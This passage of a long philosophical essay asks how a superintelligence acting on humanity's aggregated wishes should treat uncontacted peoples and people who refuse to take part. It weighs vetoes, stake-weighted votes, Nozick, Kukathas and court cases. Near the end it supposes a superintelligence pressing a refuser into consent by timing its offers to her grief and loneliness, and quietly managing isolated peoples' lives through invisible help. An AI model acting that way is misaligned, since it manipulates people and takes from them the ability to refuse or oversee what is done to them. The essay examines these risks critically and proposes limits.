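Campaigners for a ban want governments to stop the project, but Ruth might claim the right to stop it alone. She could argue that control over her own body is worth little once a machine exists that could override it as soon as its instructions changed. A scoped veto would then have to cover the machine's existence. Her argument has some force, because most people would expect a neighbour to ask before storing explosives next door, even if the explosives never went off, and Ruth has less choice than the neighbour's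 street would give her, since she cannot move away from the machine.

But people who would be harmed without the machine can make the same argument. A mother in Malawi whose children may die of malaria if nobody builds it has not consented to that either. If both women could veto whatever endangered them, they would forbid both building the machine and not building it, but one of the two has to happen. Ruth's veto takes priority only if everyone first accepts a world without the machine as the baseline. Her veto might also stop a careful developer who respected it while a careless one carried on.

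Yudkowsky suggests that a *Last Judge*, someone chosen for tolerance, might look at the predicted outcome before launch and answer only yes or no. He is uneasy about this, and asks whether the past should have a veto over the future. Many Americans of 1800 would have recoiled if shown the America of 2000, some of them because slavery had ended. Such reactions are a reason to deny the veto to any one person, but they don't entitle the builders to go ahead.

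Arbital gives a similar power to the people who contributed to the project. The machine would work out what the contributors would want, weighted by how much each contributed, and use the result to approve or reject the plan it had based on everyone's wishes. If the plan failed this test, the machine would try again without the wishes of people who would ignore everyone else if they had the power. If the new plan failed too, the machine would shut down. Arbital's defence is that "our own power may not be used against us". Ruth has no power over the project, but she will have to live under it, which seems at least as good a reason to give her a say in whether it starts.

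A proportional veto would give someone who refuses superintelligence altogether little power to block it. If 30 percent of humanity opposed all 100 designs for a superintelligence, the formula would let them strike off 29. Because some option always survives, they could influence which machine the builders made but could not stop them from making one.

An approval threshold fits Ruth's objection better. Under the simplest rule that Dong and colleagues discuss, society consents only to options that a fixed share of people approve, so it may consent to none. They let whoever uses the rule choose the share and mention 90 percent as a possibility. If the builders needed approval from 90 percent of everyone alive, just over 800 million people could stop them by withholding it. Ruth would not have to vote, because her absence would count against the machine. She would presumably accept that if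 she wants no machine at all, but counting absence as opposition would misrepresent a Jehovah's Witness who stayed away from every vote.

The silence of isolated peoples would also count on the side of caution, but 10,000 people could hardly ever decide the matter. The 2 billion people who are offline could, because they are about a quarter of humanity. To reach 90 percent, the builders would have to find more than a billion of them, explain the plan and get their agreement.

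## What changes if they are left out of the count?

Leaving both groups out would be far simpler. The builders of a superintelligence could ask everyone able and willing to answer, act on what they said, and treat isolated peoples and refusers like people who don't vote in an election.

People left out of the count lose their say, though those who are counted can still consider their interests. A two-year-old has no vote, but governments vaccinate her and prosecute people who hurt her because the adults who vote care what happens to her. Isolated peoples could fare as well if the people in the count cared about them. But a two-year-old has some advantages over them. Her parents can vote, politicians meet children all the time, and she will be able to vote in about 16 years.

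An AI could also have a fixed duty not to destroy anyone's home, whether or not they were counted. Without such a rule, an isolated people would depend on the goodwill of strangers, which might change if the price of gold rose.

Ruth, the invented refuser, asked to be left out, but she never asked the AI to stop taking her survival into account. If refusing meant losing that protection, the builders would in effect be forcing people to take part.

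### Why count people who have never heard of AI?

Arbital gives four reasons why CEV should include "uncontacted tribes who've never heard about AI", very young children, and people frozen after death in the hope of revival, even though none of them can currently vote for or against anything. First, CEV is partly an attempt by the builders not to be jerks, and ignoring the wishes of powerless living people seems worse in that respect than ignoring those of the powerless dead. Second, these people will be present in the future that the machine shapes. Third, their relatives might take offence at their exclusion. Fourth, including everyone alive keeps the boundary simple.

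Arbital's simple boundary is a *Schelling point*, named after the economist Thomas Schelling: an answer that people can settle on without discussing it because it stands out. For example, two strangers trying to find each other in New York might both go to Grand Central station. If each faction drew up its own list of who counts, they would fight over the lists, but many of them might accept "the people who are still alive". Even *In favour of a selective CEV initial dynamic*, an essay that proposes beginning with only a chosen subset of humanity, agrees that the universal count fully meets this standard.

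Offence to relatives is the weakest of the four reasons. Waorani leaders would surely object if the builders ignored the Tagaeri and Taromenane, but as far as anyone knows, the people of North Sentinel Island have no close relatives elsewhere who could object on their behalf.

The other three reasons have to explain why isolated peoples are counted while other mammals and the dead are not. Arbital argues that leaving animals out need not be permanent. If most people would decide on reflection that animals should have a say, people's extrapolated wishes would include that, and the machine would act on it. But if the programmers included animals at the start and were wrong to do so, the mistake might be permanent. Animals' extrapolated wishes might also be bizarre, and animals could outvote us.

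Arbital admits that the builders could use much the same arguments to count nobody but themselves. So it adds another argument, that animals do not sponsor the project, permit it, or get angry at people who seem to be taking over the world. It makes a similar point about the dead, saying that Leo Szilard, the physicist who conceived of the nuclear chain reaction, "won't rise from the grave and rebuke us" for leaving him out.

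That argument also works against isolated peoples, who do not sponsor the project and cannot be angry with programmers they have never heard of. If a place in the count depended on being able to help or obstruct the builders, isolated peoples would be left out, along with Szilard and the mammals.

Still, isolated people differ from both the dead and animals, for separate reasons. The dead have no future in which the machine could hurt them. Animals do, but their wishes may be alien to ours, and there are enough of them to outweigh humans in the count. Isolated people are alive and human, and 10,000 of them could not outvote anyone, so if including them were a mistake, it would be a very small one. Someone who thinks a pig's wishes matter as much as a person's will not accept the line between animals and isolated people, but she would presumably want to add the pigs rather than remove the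 people.

A commenter on the Arbital page denies that equal weight for the living is a strong Schelling point. The commenter imagines Alice, who wants equal weight for every living person, arguing with four others. Bob wants to include every creature whose wishes a machine could plausibly extrapolate. Carol, who is rich, wants people weighted by their current influence. Dennis wants to include all humans who have ever lived, and Evelyn, who has many children, wants to include future generations. None of their answers stands out clearly enough to end the argument.

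If the aim is to prevent conflict, the commenter continues, it would be natural to give each person enough influence that they have no reason to turn against the project. Equal weights would give researchers, investors and regulators such a reason, because they would lose most of the influence they have now. Someone replying on the page points to newly added sections about whom to include, but doubts that these will satisfy the commenter.

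The commenter is probably right that a bargain among people who can wreck the project would not give everyone equal weight. Refusers would get more weight the more trouble they could cause, and isolated peoples would get none, because they have no way to disrupt the project. Isolated peoples' claim to be counted therefore depends mostly on the first of the four reasons, that ignoring powerless people is wrong.

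### How often would their votes matter?

Suppose the world votes yes or no on a proposal, every vote counts equally, and all 10,000 isolated people in the Americas would vote no. They would change the result only if the proposal would otherwise have won by 10,000 votes or fewer out of roughly 8 billion. If every margin from unanimous rejection to unanimous approval were equally likely, that would happen for about one proposal in 1.6 million. Close results may be more common than this assumes, but even if they were a hundred times as common, the isolated voters would change the result for only about one proposal in 16,000.

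Giving isolated peoples an equal vote would take almost nothing from everyone else, but it would also win them almost nothing and do little to protect them. It would still recognise them as members of humanity, which matters to people who think the AI should act in everyone's name.

There may be many more refusers than uncontacted people, and leaving refusers out can reverse a result. If 48 of 100 people support a proposal and 52 oppose it, but 10 of the opponents refuse to take part, the proposal passes by 48 to 42. Leaving out refusers can also make people seem to agree more than they do. If 70 of 100 people approve of a plan and the other 30 refuse to answer, the count will show unanimous approval.

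### Power in proportion to stake

An equal vote does little for isolated peoples because it gives a person whose home is at risk no more power than someone on another continent who will never notice the result. Harry Brighouse and Marc Fleurbaey, in *Democracy and Proportionality* (2010), argue that people's power in a decision should be proportional to their stakes in it, meaning how much difference the available options make to their interests. Feeling strongly about an issue does not by itself increase someone's stake, so Ruth would get no extra weight for the strength of her principles.

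On this view, equal votes suit national elections because citizens' stakes there are roughly equal. Towns run their own affairs because their residents have most of the stake, and each person decides alone what to believe because nobody else has a stake in it. Brighouse and Fleurbaey also point out that every election so far has used unequal weights, since foreigners get a weight of zero.

Konya, Turan and colleagues suggest in *Deliberative Technology for Alignment* (2023) that an AI system that affects only some people should follow those people's wishes, while a superintelligence that affected everyone should probably follow the wishes of all humanity. But a superintelligence would also make many local decisions. If it counted only the people affected by a decision about one stretch of forest, it would mostly be counting the people who live there.

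Brighouse and Fleurbaey give the weight of person *i* in a choice between options *x* and *y* as

|*f*(*I*ᵢ(*x*)) − *f*(*I*ᵢ(*y*))|

where *I*ᵢ(*x*) measures how well option *x* serves that person's interests, and *f* is a function that can give extra importance to people who are badly off. They prove that if everyone votes according to their interests, the option that wins is always the one with the higher total of *f*-adjusted interests. The proof is short. The winning side has more weight in total, and the weights are the gains and losses themselves, so the gains must exceed the losses.

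Suppose a proposed road would bring miners and disease into a reserve and kill the 400 isolated people who live there. Each would lose 30 years of life on average, or about 10,950 days. A million other people would use the road and each save time worth three days of life. Assume for simplicity that *f* treats every day alike. The road wins by 1,000,000 to 400 if every vote counts equally. Weighting the votes by stake gives 3 million in favour and 4.38 million against, so the 400 prevail. Unlike the proportional veto, stake weighting gives a very small group real power when it has a great deal to lose.

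But if the road were worth five days to each user, the vote would be 5 million days to 4.38 million, and the 400 would lose. The protection is even weaker on a world scale. If all 10,000 isolated people in the Americas lost 30 years of life each, the total would be about 110 million days, or 20 minutes for each of the world's 8 billion people. A convenience worth slightly more than 20 minutes of life to everyone else would therefore outweigh their deaths.

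The function *f* can increase the convenience needed to outweigh the loss of an isolated people. If it made each isolated person's loss count 100 times as much, the convenience would have to be worth about 33 hours to everyone else. Angell and Huseby, in *The All Affected Principle*, would not allow this adjustment, because they think a vote's weight should depend on how much the decision affects the voter, not on how well off the voter is. With or without the adjustment, a large enough convenience would still outweigh the loss. Anyone who thinks that no convenience could justify wiping out a people needs a rule that the count cannot override.

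A person's stake in a decision also shows how much it matters to them, but not how they would vote. Brighouse and Fleurbaey use this to explain why people still need to vote when everyone's stakes are known. This limit hardly matters for the road, because nobody doubts how the 400 would vote, but it matters a lot for the malaria release, where isolated people have a large stake and nobody knows how they would vote.

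Brighouse and Fleurbaey would let trustees use the voting power of people who cannot represent themselves, such as young children. They would choose the trustees most likely to take correct account of those people's interests. A trustee could also act for isolated people, who are competent but absent. That trustee would cast a very heavy vote based on a guess, and the weight of the vote would increase the damage a wrong guess could do.

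### What does a missing vote count as?

In June 2017 Puerto Rico, a US territory, voted on whether to become a state. The Popular Democratic Party, which opposed statehood, objected to the wording of the ballot and told its supporters to stay home. Statehood won 97 percent of the votes, but only 23 percent of registered voters voted. In 2020, when opponents did vote, turnout was about 55 percent and statehood won with just over 52 percent.

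The boycott of Puerto Rico's 2017 statehood vote worked because the result did not bind the US Congress, which could see the turnout and took no action. A machine built to carry out whatever the voters chose would have made Puerto Rico a state, because almost everyone who voted chose statehood.

In Italy, a referendum to repeal a law is valid only if more than half of the electorate takes part, so opponents can defeat it by abstaining as well as by voting no. In June 2025 Italians voted on four questions about employment law and one about citizenship, which would have cut the residence requirement for most foreign applicants from ten years to five. Parties in the governing coalition encouraged people to abstain. Prime Minister Giorgia Meloni went to a polling station but did not take any ballot papers. Turnout was about 30 percent, so all five proposals failed, although each won a majority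 of the votes cast.

A smaller electorate might have 100 people and a quorum of 50. Forty-five people support a proposal and vote for it, 10 oppose it, and the other 45 stay home whatever happens. People may take their names off the register, and the quorum is always half of those who remain on it.

| What the 10 opponents do | Votes cast | Quorum | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vote no | 55 | 50 | Passes, 45 to 10 |
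| Stay home | 45 | 50 | Fails |
| Leave the register | 45 | 45 | Passes, 45 to 0 |

The opponents win if they stay home, because turnout then misses the quorum, but they lose if they vote. They also lose if they refuse any part in the vote and leave the register, because that lowers the quorum.

Ruth's request that the machine not count her fits the bottom row best, since her absence then counts neither for nor against the proposal, as in a simple majority vote with no quorum. A refuser who wants to prevent anyone from building the machine would prefer the middle row, where her absence counts against the proposal, so no single rule suits both of them. The builders could at least publish the number of refusers next to the result, so that nobody mistakes the participants' agreement for humanity's.

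Brighouse and Fleurbaey notice that abstention sometimes helps the people a decision affects most. Suppose 40 percent of voters have a lot at stake and the other 60 percent have very little. When all votes count equally, the minority will still win if more than a third of the majority don't vote. This doesn't help isolated peoples, who often have the most at stake and can never vote.

### Whom do AI developers ask?

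Konya and colleagues define the will of humanity as the combined wills of every living person, and imagine recording it in a table with one row for each human. AI developers have asked far fewer people for their views, and the questions were about how today's AI systems should behave or which risks matter most, not what a superintelligence should do.

In 2023 Anthropic and the Collective Intelligence Project, a nonprofit that runs public consultations on technology, invited about 1,000 Americans to propose rules for a chatbot and vote on one another's proposals. The organisers meant the sample to represent American adults, but they screened for people already somewhat familiar with generative AI. That year Meta also held an online forum on AI chatbots with about 1,500 people in Brazil, Germany, Spain and the United States.

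Citizens Foundation's *AI Risk Prioritization* (2023) describes another exercise by the Collective Intelligence Project, this time with OpenAI as the audience. The organisers again recruited about 1,000 Americans. Participants saw pairs of statements about what AI safety should ensure for the public, chose the one in each pair that mattered more to them, and could add their own concerns.

For OpenAI's *Collective alignment* (2025), about 1,000 people in 19 countries ranked possible chatbot answers to sensitive questions. About a third lived in the United States, and all had to be able to read English, a requirement that OpenAI names as a source of bias. OpenAI staff then decided which of the resulting changes to adopt. A follow-up, *CoVal* (Hitzig, Gordon and colleagues, 2026), had 982 participants, of whom 685 had taken part in the first study and 297 were newcomers from 31 countries.

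Anthis and colleagues recruited the 746 people in their study of AI representatives through Prolific, a website where people sign up for paid research, using quotas designed to match the US population. They suggest that later studies include non-Western people and people who don't use online survey platforms.

A perfectly random sample of 1,000 people would include about 250 who are offline, but about 799 times out of 800 it would include no isolated people from the Americas. The organisers of these exercises can therefore include more offline people by paying interviewers and translators, but a larger or fairer sample would do almost nothing to include isolated people.

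Refusers, by contrast, are missing because everyone in these samples had agreed to answer. A person who declined on principle looks the same in the data as one who never opened the invitation. Organisers could easily learn something about refusers by giving people who decline a box to tick for their reason, though the strictest refusers would not tick it.

Even when people are included in a sample, their views can be left out of the result. Hitzig and colleagues collected everything participants wanted from an answer, then made a shorter version with at most four compatible criteria per question. For a question about the economic advantages of polygyny in rural Senegal, the full list included a request to explain the practice's Islamic context. The short version dropped that request and kept one about gender equality. The researchers acknowledge that the short version often reflects the dominant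 views among their participants. An unusual wish from an isolated people, if anyone could collect one, would probably be cut at the same stage.

### The mosquito release without them

Leaving isolated peoples out of the vote on the malaria release would not change the result. Nearly everyone who answers wants the release, and 10,000 votes are too few to overturn that majority.

Weighting votes by stake would not change the result either. Malaria kills roughly 600,000 people each year, mostly young children. If each loses 60 years, one year of malaria takes about 13 billion days of life, roughly 120 times what isolated people in the Americas would lose if all of them died. The release would therefore win a stake-weighted vote even if it were certain to kill them all. Nobody expects the mosquitoes to do that, but counting votes would not protect isolated people if something went wrong in the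 forest.

Leaving out refusers might change the result of a closer vote, but not this one. If 90 people in every 100 say yes, 4 say no and 6 refuse, the release has the support of 90 percent of everyone, or 96 percent of those who answered. The machine would go ahead in either case, but it should report both figures.

Exclusion could change how the machine carries out the release. Suppose it can choose between two strains of mosquito that end malaria equally well. The cheaper one would also wipe out an insect that feeds the fish in a few Amazonian rivers, and the other costs a million dollars more. Almost nobody outside the forest has heard of the insect, so a machine that considers only the wishes of the people in the count would save the money. If it gave isolated people's interests the same weight as anyone else's, it would spend the extra million, provided the fish were worth more than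 $100 to each of them. It could do this without guessing what they think about superintelligence, because they clearly want to eat.

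## Could they be left alone instead of counted?

Counting people, guessing their wishes and weighing their interests all end with the superintelligence deciding something on their behalf. It could instead keep away from them and serve only people who wanted its help. An isolated people would keep its forest, and Ruth, the invented refuser, would go on living without a machine in charge. The no-contact principle already treats isolated peoples roughly this way. But a ministry can mostly leave a forest alone by keeping people out, while a superintelligence that runs the world outside would still affect what happens inside.

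### Nozick's independents

Robert Nozick works through a similar problem in *Anarchy, State, and Utopia*. He imagines a country without a government, where people pay private agencies to protect them and one agency comes to dominate. A few people never sign up and go on enforcing their own rights. Nozick calls them *independents* and suggests that North America might have had some if settlers had not forced Native Americans off their land. He cites the English philosopher John Locke's view that nobody may force such people to join.

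The agency has no right to interfere when two independents settle a quarrel in a way that satisfies both. But it may stop independents from punishing its clients by unreliable methods, because they might punish someone who has done nothing wrong. The killing of the Brazilian official Rieli Franciscato with an arrow in 2020 was probably such a mistake.

The ban leaves independents unable to threaten anyone who wrongs them, so Nozick says the clients, who are safer because of it, must compensate them for this disadvantage. He compares this with forbidding an epileptic to drive. The epileptic might never have hurt anyone, so the people who gain from the ban should pay the extra cost of his taking taxis instead of running a car. The cheapest way to compensate independents is usually to protect them against the agency's own clients. The agency may charge them up to what they would have spent on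 protecting themselves, and it doesn't have to protect anyone who won't pay.

Nozick's argument carries over fairly well to AI. A superintelligence could stop Ruth from blowing up a data centre that she wrongly believed was about to kill her. It could also stop an isolated people from mistakenly shooting its users, provided that it protected them from those users. In practice, keeping the users out of the forest would usually be enough, because the two groups would never meet.

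### Paying someone who refuses to deal

Nozick defines full compensation as whatever leaves a person no worse off than if nobody had crossed the boundary set by her rights. Ruth won't take the machine's money or use its services, but Nozick lets people turn compensation down, so a fair offer would probably be enough for him. And some compensation doesn't need her agreement. If the last clinic near her with human doctors were going to close because of AI, the machine's users could pay to keep it open. She would then be no worse off, and she wouldn't have accepted anything from the machine.

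Nobody can make an offer to an isolated people. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Robert Nozick’s Political Philosophy* explains that, in this part of his book, Nozick lets people cross someone's boundary without consent if they compensate for the loss. If compensation is impossible, as it is for killing, they need consent. If nobody can compensate an isolated people, then by the same reasoning nobody may do anything that leaves it worse off, and its members have something close to a scoped veto. Nozick's argument therefore protects them more strictly than it protects Ruth, although he doesn't draw that conclusion.

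The machine's users could also save a share for isolated peoples. If a superintelligence made everyone richer, an equal share would cost everyone else almost nothing. These peoples or their descendants could claim it if they ever made contact, but it wouldn't help anyone who died before then.

The encyclopedia also points out that a right against ending up worse off gives no protection from someone who improves your life against your will. This weakness matters a great deal for a helpful machine. Nozick opposed such paternalism, and later in the book he treats a property right as the right to decide what happens to a thing, whatever compensation others pay. That version of rights would protect isolated peoples and Ruth from unwanted help, but it would also bring back most of the problems of a veto.

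### Communities that people may leave

The political theorist Chandran Kukathas defends leaving closed communities alone even when outsiders dislike how they treat their members. His book *The Liberal Archipelago* (2003) compares society to a group of islands, each with its own way of life. In *Illiberal groups in a liberal society*, Norton (2003) summarises Kukathas as arguing that minority groups should have no special rights but may run themselves illiberally, and that members who don't like it can leave.

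Kukathas bases this on freedom of association. According to Fagan's *Escaping the Cultural Context of Human Rights* (2006), Kukathas would tolerate a community even if it did not share liberal values, as long as it did not stop its members from leaving. In Big Think's *Plato and Hobbes*, he contrasts this with thinking in terms of justice, where people work out what is right and then enforce it. CEV looks rather like the approach he rejects, since the machine works out what people would agree on and then acts on it.

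Critics ask whether people are really free to leave if a sheltered upbringing has made the outside world baffling. According to the Mises Institute's *The Inviolable Conscience*, Kukathas replies that people can be free to leave even when leaving is extremely hard. Fagan is unconvinced, and treats the theory as an example of how not to reconcile human rights with cultural diversity.

By Kukathas's standard, many isolated people are free to leave, however dangerous leaving may be. Ruth is worse off in one respect, because if a single superintelligence runs everything outside her community, she will still be within its reach wherever she moves. Nozick asks "exit to where?" about a man in a similar position, whose enemy has bought all the land around him.

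### Air, rivers and influenza

Carbon dioxide mixes through the whole atmosphere, so a machine cannot give its users one climate and the people in the forest another. Outsiders have already warmed the forest, so doing nothing would not leave it alone either. If the machine removed carbon dioxide until the worst droughts became rarer, it would change the weather over isolated peoples without asking them, but it would also bring back something closer to the weather their grandparents knew.

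Nozick would permit pollution when its benefits could cover the cost of compensating the people it harms. Airlines might pay to soundproof the houses near an airport, for example. Nobody can send a payment to an isolated people, so the machine would have to prevent the damage. It could stop miners from putting mercury into a river upstream, which would protect the people who drink from it without anyone approaching them.

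People carry diseases across borders. In July 2020, during the COVID-19 pandemic, a judge on Brazil's Supreme Court ordered the government to set up health barriers to protect isolated peoples. A superintelligence could do much more of this kind, such as vaccinating everyone who lives or works near a reserve. This is probably the best kind of protection available, because the people who have to change their behaviour can agree to it.

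Ruth lives among the machine's users, so even a good barrier would not help her much. In *Why We Need Amistics for AI* (The New Atlantis, 2024), Brian Boyd suggests that communities should choose their technologies as deliberately as the Amish do. Such a community could keep AI out of its homes and schools, but not out of the companies that set its members' wages or the army that defends them. Boyd recognises this, and calls for a general ban on autonomous weapons that kill people. As he puts it, even if you weren't interested in AI, "AI would be interested in you." AI companies speak for all of humanity partly because they know AI will affect everyone.

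### A guard also has power over those inside

Somebody has to keep miners and missionaries out of the forest, and a superintelligence would do it better than a few officials at a river post. But it would have to decide where the border runs, and if it drew the border as badly as Ecuador drew its intangible zone, it would then enforce that border without lapses.

It would also have to decide who counts as an intruder. If it turned back the Huni Kuin, who leave gifts for their isolated neighbours, it would end a relationship that both sides may value. If it stopped people coming out, even for their own safety, it would be imprisoning them. It should therefore act only against people trying to get in, and let neighbours continue any dealings the isolated people already accept.

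Violence inside the border is a harder case. Nozick's agency may not interfere between independents who are both content with how they settle disputes, but it may help an unwilling victim. If one isolated group attacked another, the machine would have to be watching from a distance to detect that a victim was unwilling, and staying out would sometimes mean letting a massacre happen.

The people inside could not see this guard or dismiss it. The machine's users would give it orders, and they might one day want the gold under the forest and tell it to stop guarding the place. So isolated peoples would still depend on a count that leaves them out, unless the machine's builders made the protection permanent. To do that, the builders would have to trust their own judgement more than Yudkowsky trusts his.

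### Children born into a refusal

Ruth chose to refuse, but her daughter did not. Three Amish families in Wisconsin raised a similar problem when they took their children, aged 14 and 15, out of school after the eighth grade. The state required attendance until 16 and fined the fathers five dollars each.

In *Wisconsin v. Yoder* (1972), the US Supreme Court ruled for the Amish parents because high school placed a unique and substantial burden on their faith, according to the University of South Carolina's *Wisconsin v. Yoder*. Chief Justice Warren Burger, who wrote the opinion, was much impressed by the Amish way of life, according to the encyclopedia entry *Wisconsin v. Yoder 406 U.S. 205 (1972)*. Justice Byron White agreed with the result but pointed out that many Amish children leave their communities as adults, and that the state has an interest in preparing them for that.

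Justice William O. Douglas dissented in part because the parents' wishes had decided a question about their children's lives. A child might want to be a pianist or an astronaut, he wrote, and would need more schooling to become one. Only one of the three children, Frieda Yoder, had testified that she opposed high school on religious grounds. Douglas agreed with the ruling in her father's case, but he wanted a court to hear the other two children before ruling on theirs.

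His approach would work well enough for Ruth's daughter. Ruth could keep her child's data away from the machine for some years, but the girl should decide for herself once she is old enough to understand the question. The Amish do something similar by baptising people only when they are old enough to choose. Medical treatment should not wait that long. In *Prince v. Massachusetts* (1944), the Supreme Court said that parents may make martyrs of themselves but not of their children, and American courts have often ordered blood transfusions for the children of Jehovah's Witnesses.

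Nobody can put Douglas's question to a child on North Sentinel Island. Nozick says that children in closed communities must somehow learn what other lives are possible, and admits that this is difficult. Children of isolated peoples can't learn this without contact, so leaving them alone means accepting that each generation inherits a refusal it had no chance to reconsider. That is a real loss, but contact would also take a choice away from the children, because it could kill them or their parents, and a child whose people had lost their forest could no longer choose the life her grandparents had.

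### Rescue without being asked

After the Indian Ocean tsunami of December 2004, India sent a helicopter to see whether the Sentinelese had survived. A man came out onto the beach and aimed an arrow at it. He evidently did not want the helicopter there, but the crew could not tell from this whether he would have wanted a warning of the wave.

Sapiens notes that the UN Declaration on the Rights of Indigenous Peoples grants autonomy in "internal and local affairs", and asks whether that would cover a threat to a whole people's survival. It surely would not cover an asteroid heading for Earth. The machine should deflect the asteroid whether or not everybody had agreed, since nobody has a right to deny that protection to others.

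A smaller asteroid makes a better test. In 1908 an object from space flattened about 2,000 square kilometres of Siberian forest. Suppose a similar one were going to hit a reserve and nothing else. Deflecting it in space would leave the forest as it was and wouldn't impose a new way of life on anyone inside. An isolated people would seem to lose nothing by this, and the wish not to die is one of the few that a machine can safely attribute to them. Even Nozick, who gives rights priority over almost everything, left open whether rights might give way to prevent "catastrophic moral horror".

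An epidemic is more difficult because the help has to reach people's bodies. Suppose influenza gets into a group of 100 and would kill 25 of them, in line with the average for past epidemics. The machine could spread a treatment through the air that would cut the deaths to two if it worked but kill everyone if it went wrong. The treatment would need about a 23 percent chance of going wrong to be as deadly, on average, as doing nothing. On those numbers, most people would want the machine to act.

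Outsiders would also have brought the influenza, so treating it would be closer to repairing damage than to doing a favour. But the machine would have to know about the epidemic. Satellite images of fewer fires or overgrown gardens could give it some evidence. Catching the disease early would take much closer watching, so a promise of rescue in every emergency would require permanent surveillance.

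Some emergencies unfold over generations. Sapiens discusses how long a small population can stay healthy when its members have children only with one another. If a group of 50 were slowly dying out, saving it might mean introducing strangers or altering the children's genes. The machine would then be deciding what sort of people they became, which goes well beyond rescue, even if the group would otherwise disappear.

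### Help that nobody sees

Help can be invisible to the people it reaches without being a secret from everyone else. In the influenza case, invisible help would avoid the strangers, further disease and perhaps lasting dependence on outsiders that visible help would bring. To the isolated people it would look like luck, which they have to live with anyway. If the machine can predict with confidence that they want their children to live, it seems cruel to let the children die because nobody could ask permission.

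Invisible help is a problem because the people could never refuse it or complain about it. They might also draw false conclusions from it. If the machine cured every fever that a healer treated with a certain bark, the healer would come to trust the bark, and people would die if the machine ever stopped. The argument for invisible help also has no obvious stopping point. A machine that began by stopping influenza might go on to snakebites, then deaths in childbirth, then killings, and eventually manage every serious event in the lives of people who believed they were on their own and had no way to find out otherwise.

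Three limits would help. The machine would act only against dangers that outsiders had caused or that threatened to wipe out a whole people. It would do the least needed to remove the danger, then stop. It would also publish everything it did, so that relatives, courts and campaigners could object. Publication would not give isolated people a say, but somebody could at least notice if the machine was starting to manage them rather than rescue them.

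None of this justifies helping Ruth in secret. The machine can tell her about the epidemic and offer her a vaccine. If she refuses, curing her without her knowledge would be much like the transfusion for which Georgette Malette won damages. If she might infect other people, human officials can ask her to stay at home, as they would anyone else.

### Ways back in

Isolated peoples already have the right to initiate contact, and a superintelligence could make contact much safer. Vaccinated people who spoke a related language could staff posts at the edge of a reserve, with medicine ready and no instructions to persuade anybody. Anyone who visited a post would have to be free to go home, although even after a short visit they could carry an infection back to their village. A person who came out would speak and choose only for himself, not for relatives who stayed in the forest.

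Ruth could join whenever she liked. Her wishes would count from that day, but she could not reopen decisions that the machine had already carried out. If it had made all the important, irreversible decisions in its first year, a right to join in the tenth would be worth very little. Keeping the choice open for refusers therefore gives the machine's users a reason to put off irreversible decisions when waiting does little harm. This would not apply to malaria, because people would die during the delay.

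Leaving is harder than joining. Someone who has relied on the machine's medicine for 20 years may not survive without it, and the skills needed to live in the forest can disappear within a generation.

### Can a superintelligence make an offer without pressure?

In a 1969 essay on coercion, Nozick distinguished threats from offers by what happens to a person who says no. Refusing a threat leaves her worse off than she would normally have been, while refusing an offer doesn't. Suppose the machine tells Ruth it will treat her cancer if she agrees to join the count. This is an offer if human doctors could still treat her. But if they have all retired because the machine is better, saying no leaves her without the treatment they would have given her, so it is no longer an offer.

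Even a genuine offer can wear people down if it is repeated. If the machine asked Ruth every month for five years, and she had an independent 5 percent chance of giving in each time, the chance that she would agree at some point would be about 95 percent. A superintelligence could also work out which words, and which moment of grief or loneliness, would make her most likely to accept. She might feel that she had changed her own mind.

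The remedy is to make the offer as dull as possible. People, rather than the AI, could write it, using the same words for everyone, with no deadline and no reminders. It should not improve each time someone refuses, and medicine and safety should never depend on accepting it. A parent with a dying child would still be under pressure whoever made the offer, but that pressure comes from the illness, and withholding the cure would not relieve it.

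For isolated peoples, almost any offer is a form of contact. Brazil's agents once used machetes to lure them. The Huni Kuin leave much the same objects in a house of tools, but nobody waits there to use the gifts to get people to settle. A superintelligence that wanted to offer something without pressure would do better to follow this example and let the Huni Kuin make the offer.

### Is humanity in the position of the Sentinelese?

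Some writers on AI forums think all of humanity may one day live as the Sentinelese do now, beside a power that could easily destroy or absorb them but chooses not to. They see India's restraint as a rough picture of how an aligned superintelligence would behave. Others reply that a truly benevolent power would never leave people without medicine.

The comparison is useful because it puts the reader in the islanders' position for once. It also shows how little people can rely on a promise of restraint they cannot enforce. But it fails in several ways. People would build a superintelligence and could direct it if they solved the technical problems, whereas the Sentinelese neither built India nor give it instructions. The Sentinelese also live on an island that others can avoid, while a superintelligence would share our cities and power grids. And India stays away largely because its people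 could carry diseases that would kill the islanders. A machine that could help without infecting anyone would need another reason to stay away.

The Sentinelese can also still drive visitors off with arrows. Humanity might have no comparable defense against a superintelligence, so it would need to settle the terms before building one.

### Malaria at the edge of the forest

Malaria passes between people through mosquito bites, and loggers, miners and neighbours can carry it towards the reserves of isolated peoples. To leave those peoples alone, a machine could start by curing the people who might carry malaria there, and by using the short-lived insects that might also satisfy a scoped veto. Fewer infections would then enter the forest, and nobody would have altered anything inside it. The machine would not begin by releasing mosquitoes that spread into the forest, and it might not need to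 release them at all.

This might not end malaria there. The most common malaria parasite in the Amazon can lie dormant in a person's liver for months or years, and some monkeys carry a related parasite that also infects people. If the fevers continued, the machine would have to decide whether to let the self-spreading mosquitoes in. By then, waiting would no longer delay a cure for anyone else, so the only lives at stake would be those of the people who had not consented. Malaria would not wipe them out, which weakens the case for intervening without their consent, but the case is stronger if outsiders brought the deadliest form of malaria to the Americas, as they probably did.

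Waiting could harm Fred, Yudkowsky's hunter-gatherer. His daughter could die of fever five years after malaria had ended everywhere else, and he would never know that someone could have prevented it. Supporters of leaving him alone have to be willing to defend that death, just as supporters of the release have to be willing to defend altering his forest without telling him.

Ruth cannot opt out of a world without malaria, but the machine could make the result easier for some refusers to accept. It could publish its design for the mosquitoes, then let a human laboratory test them and a health ministry decide whether to release them. That might satisfy refusers who object only to a machine acting on its own authority. Others would also object to using the machine's design, and the machine could leave them alone only by withholding it and letting other people's children die of malaria.
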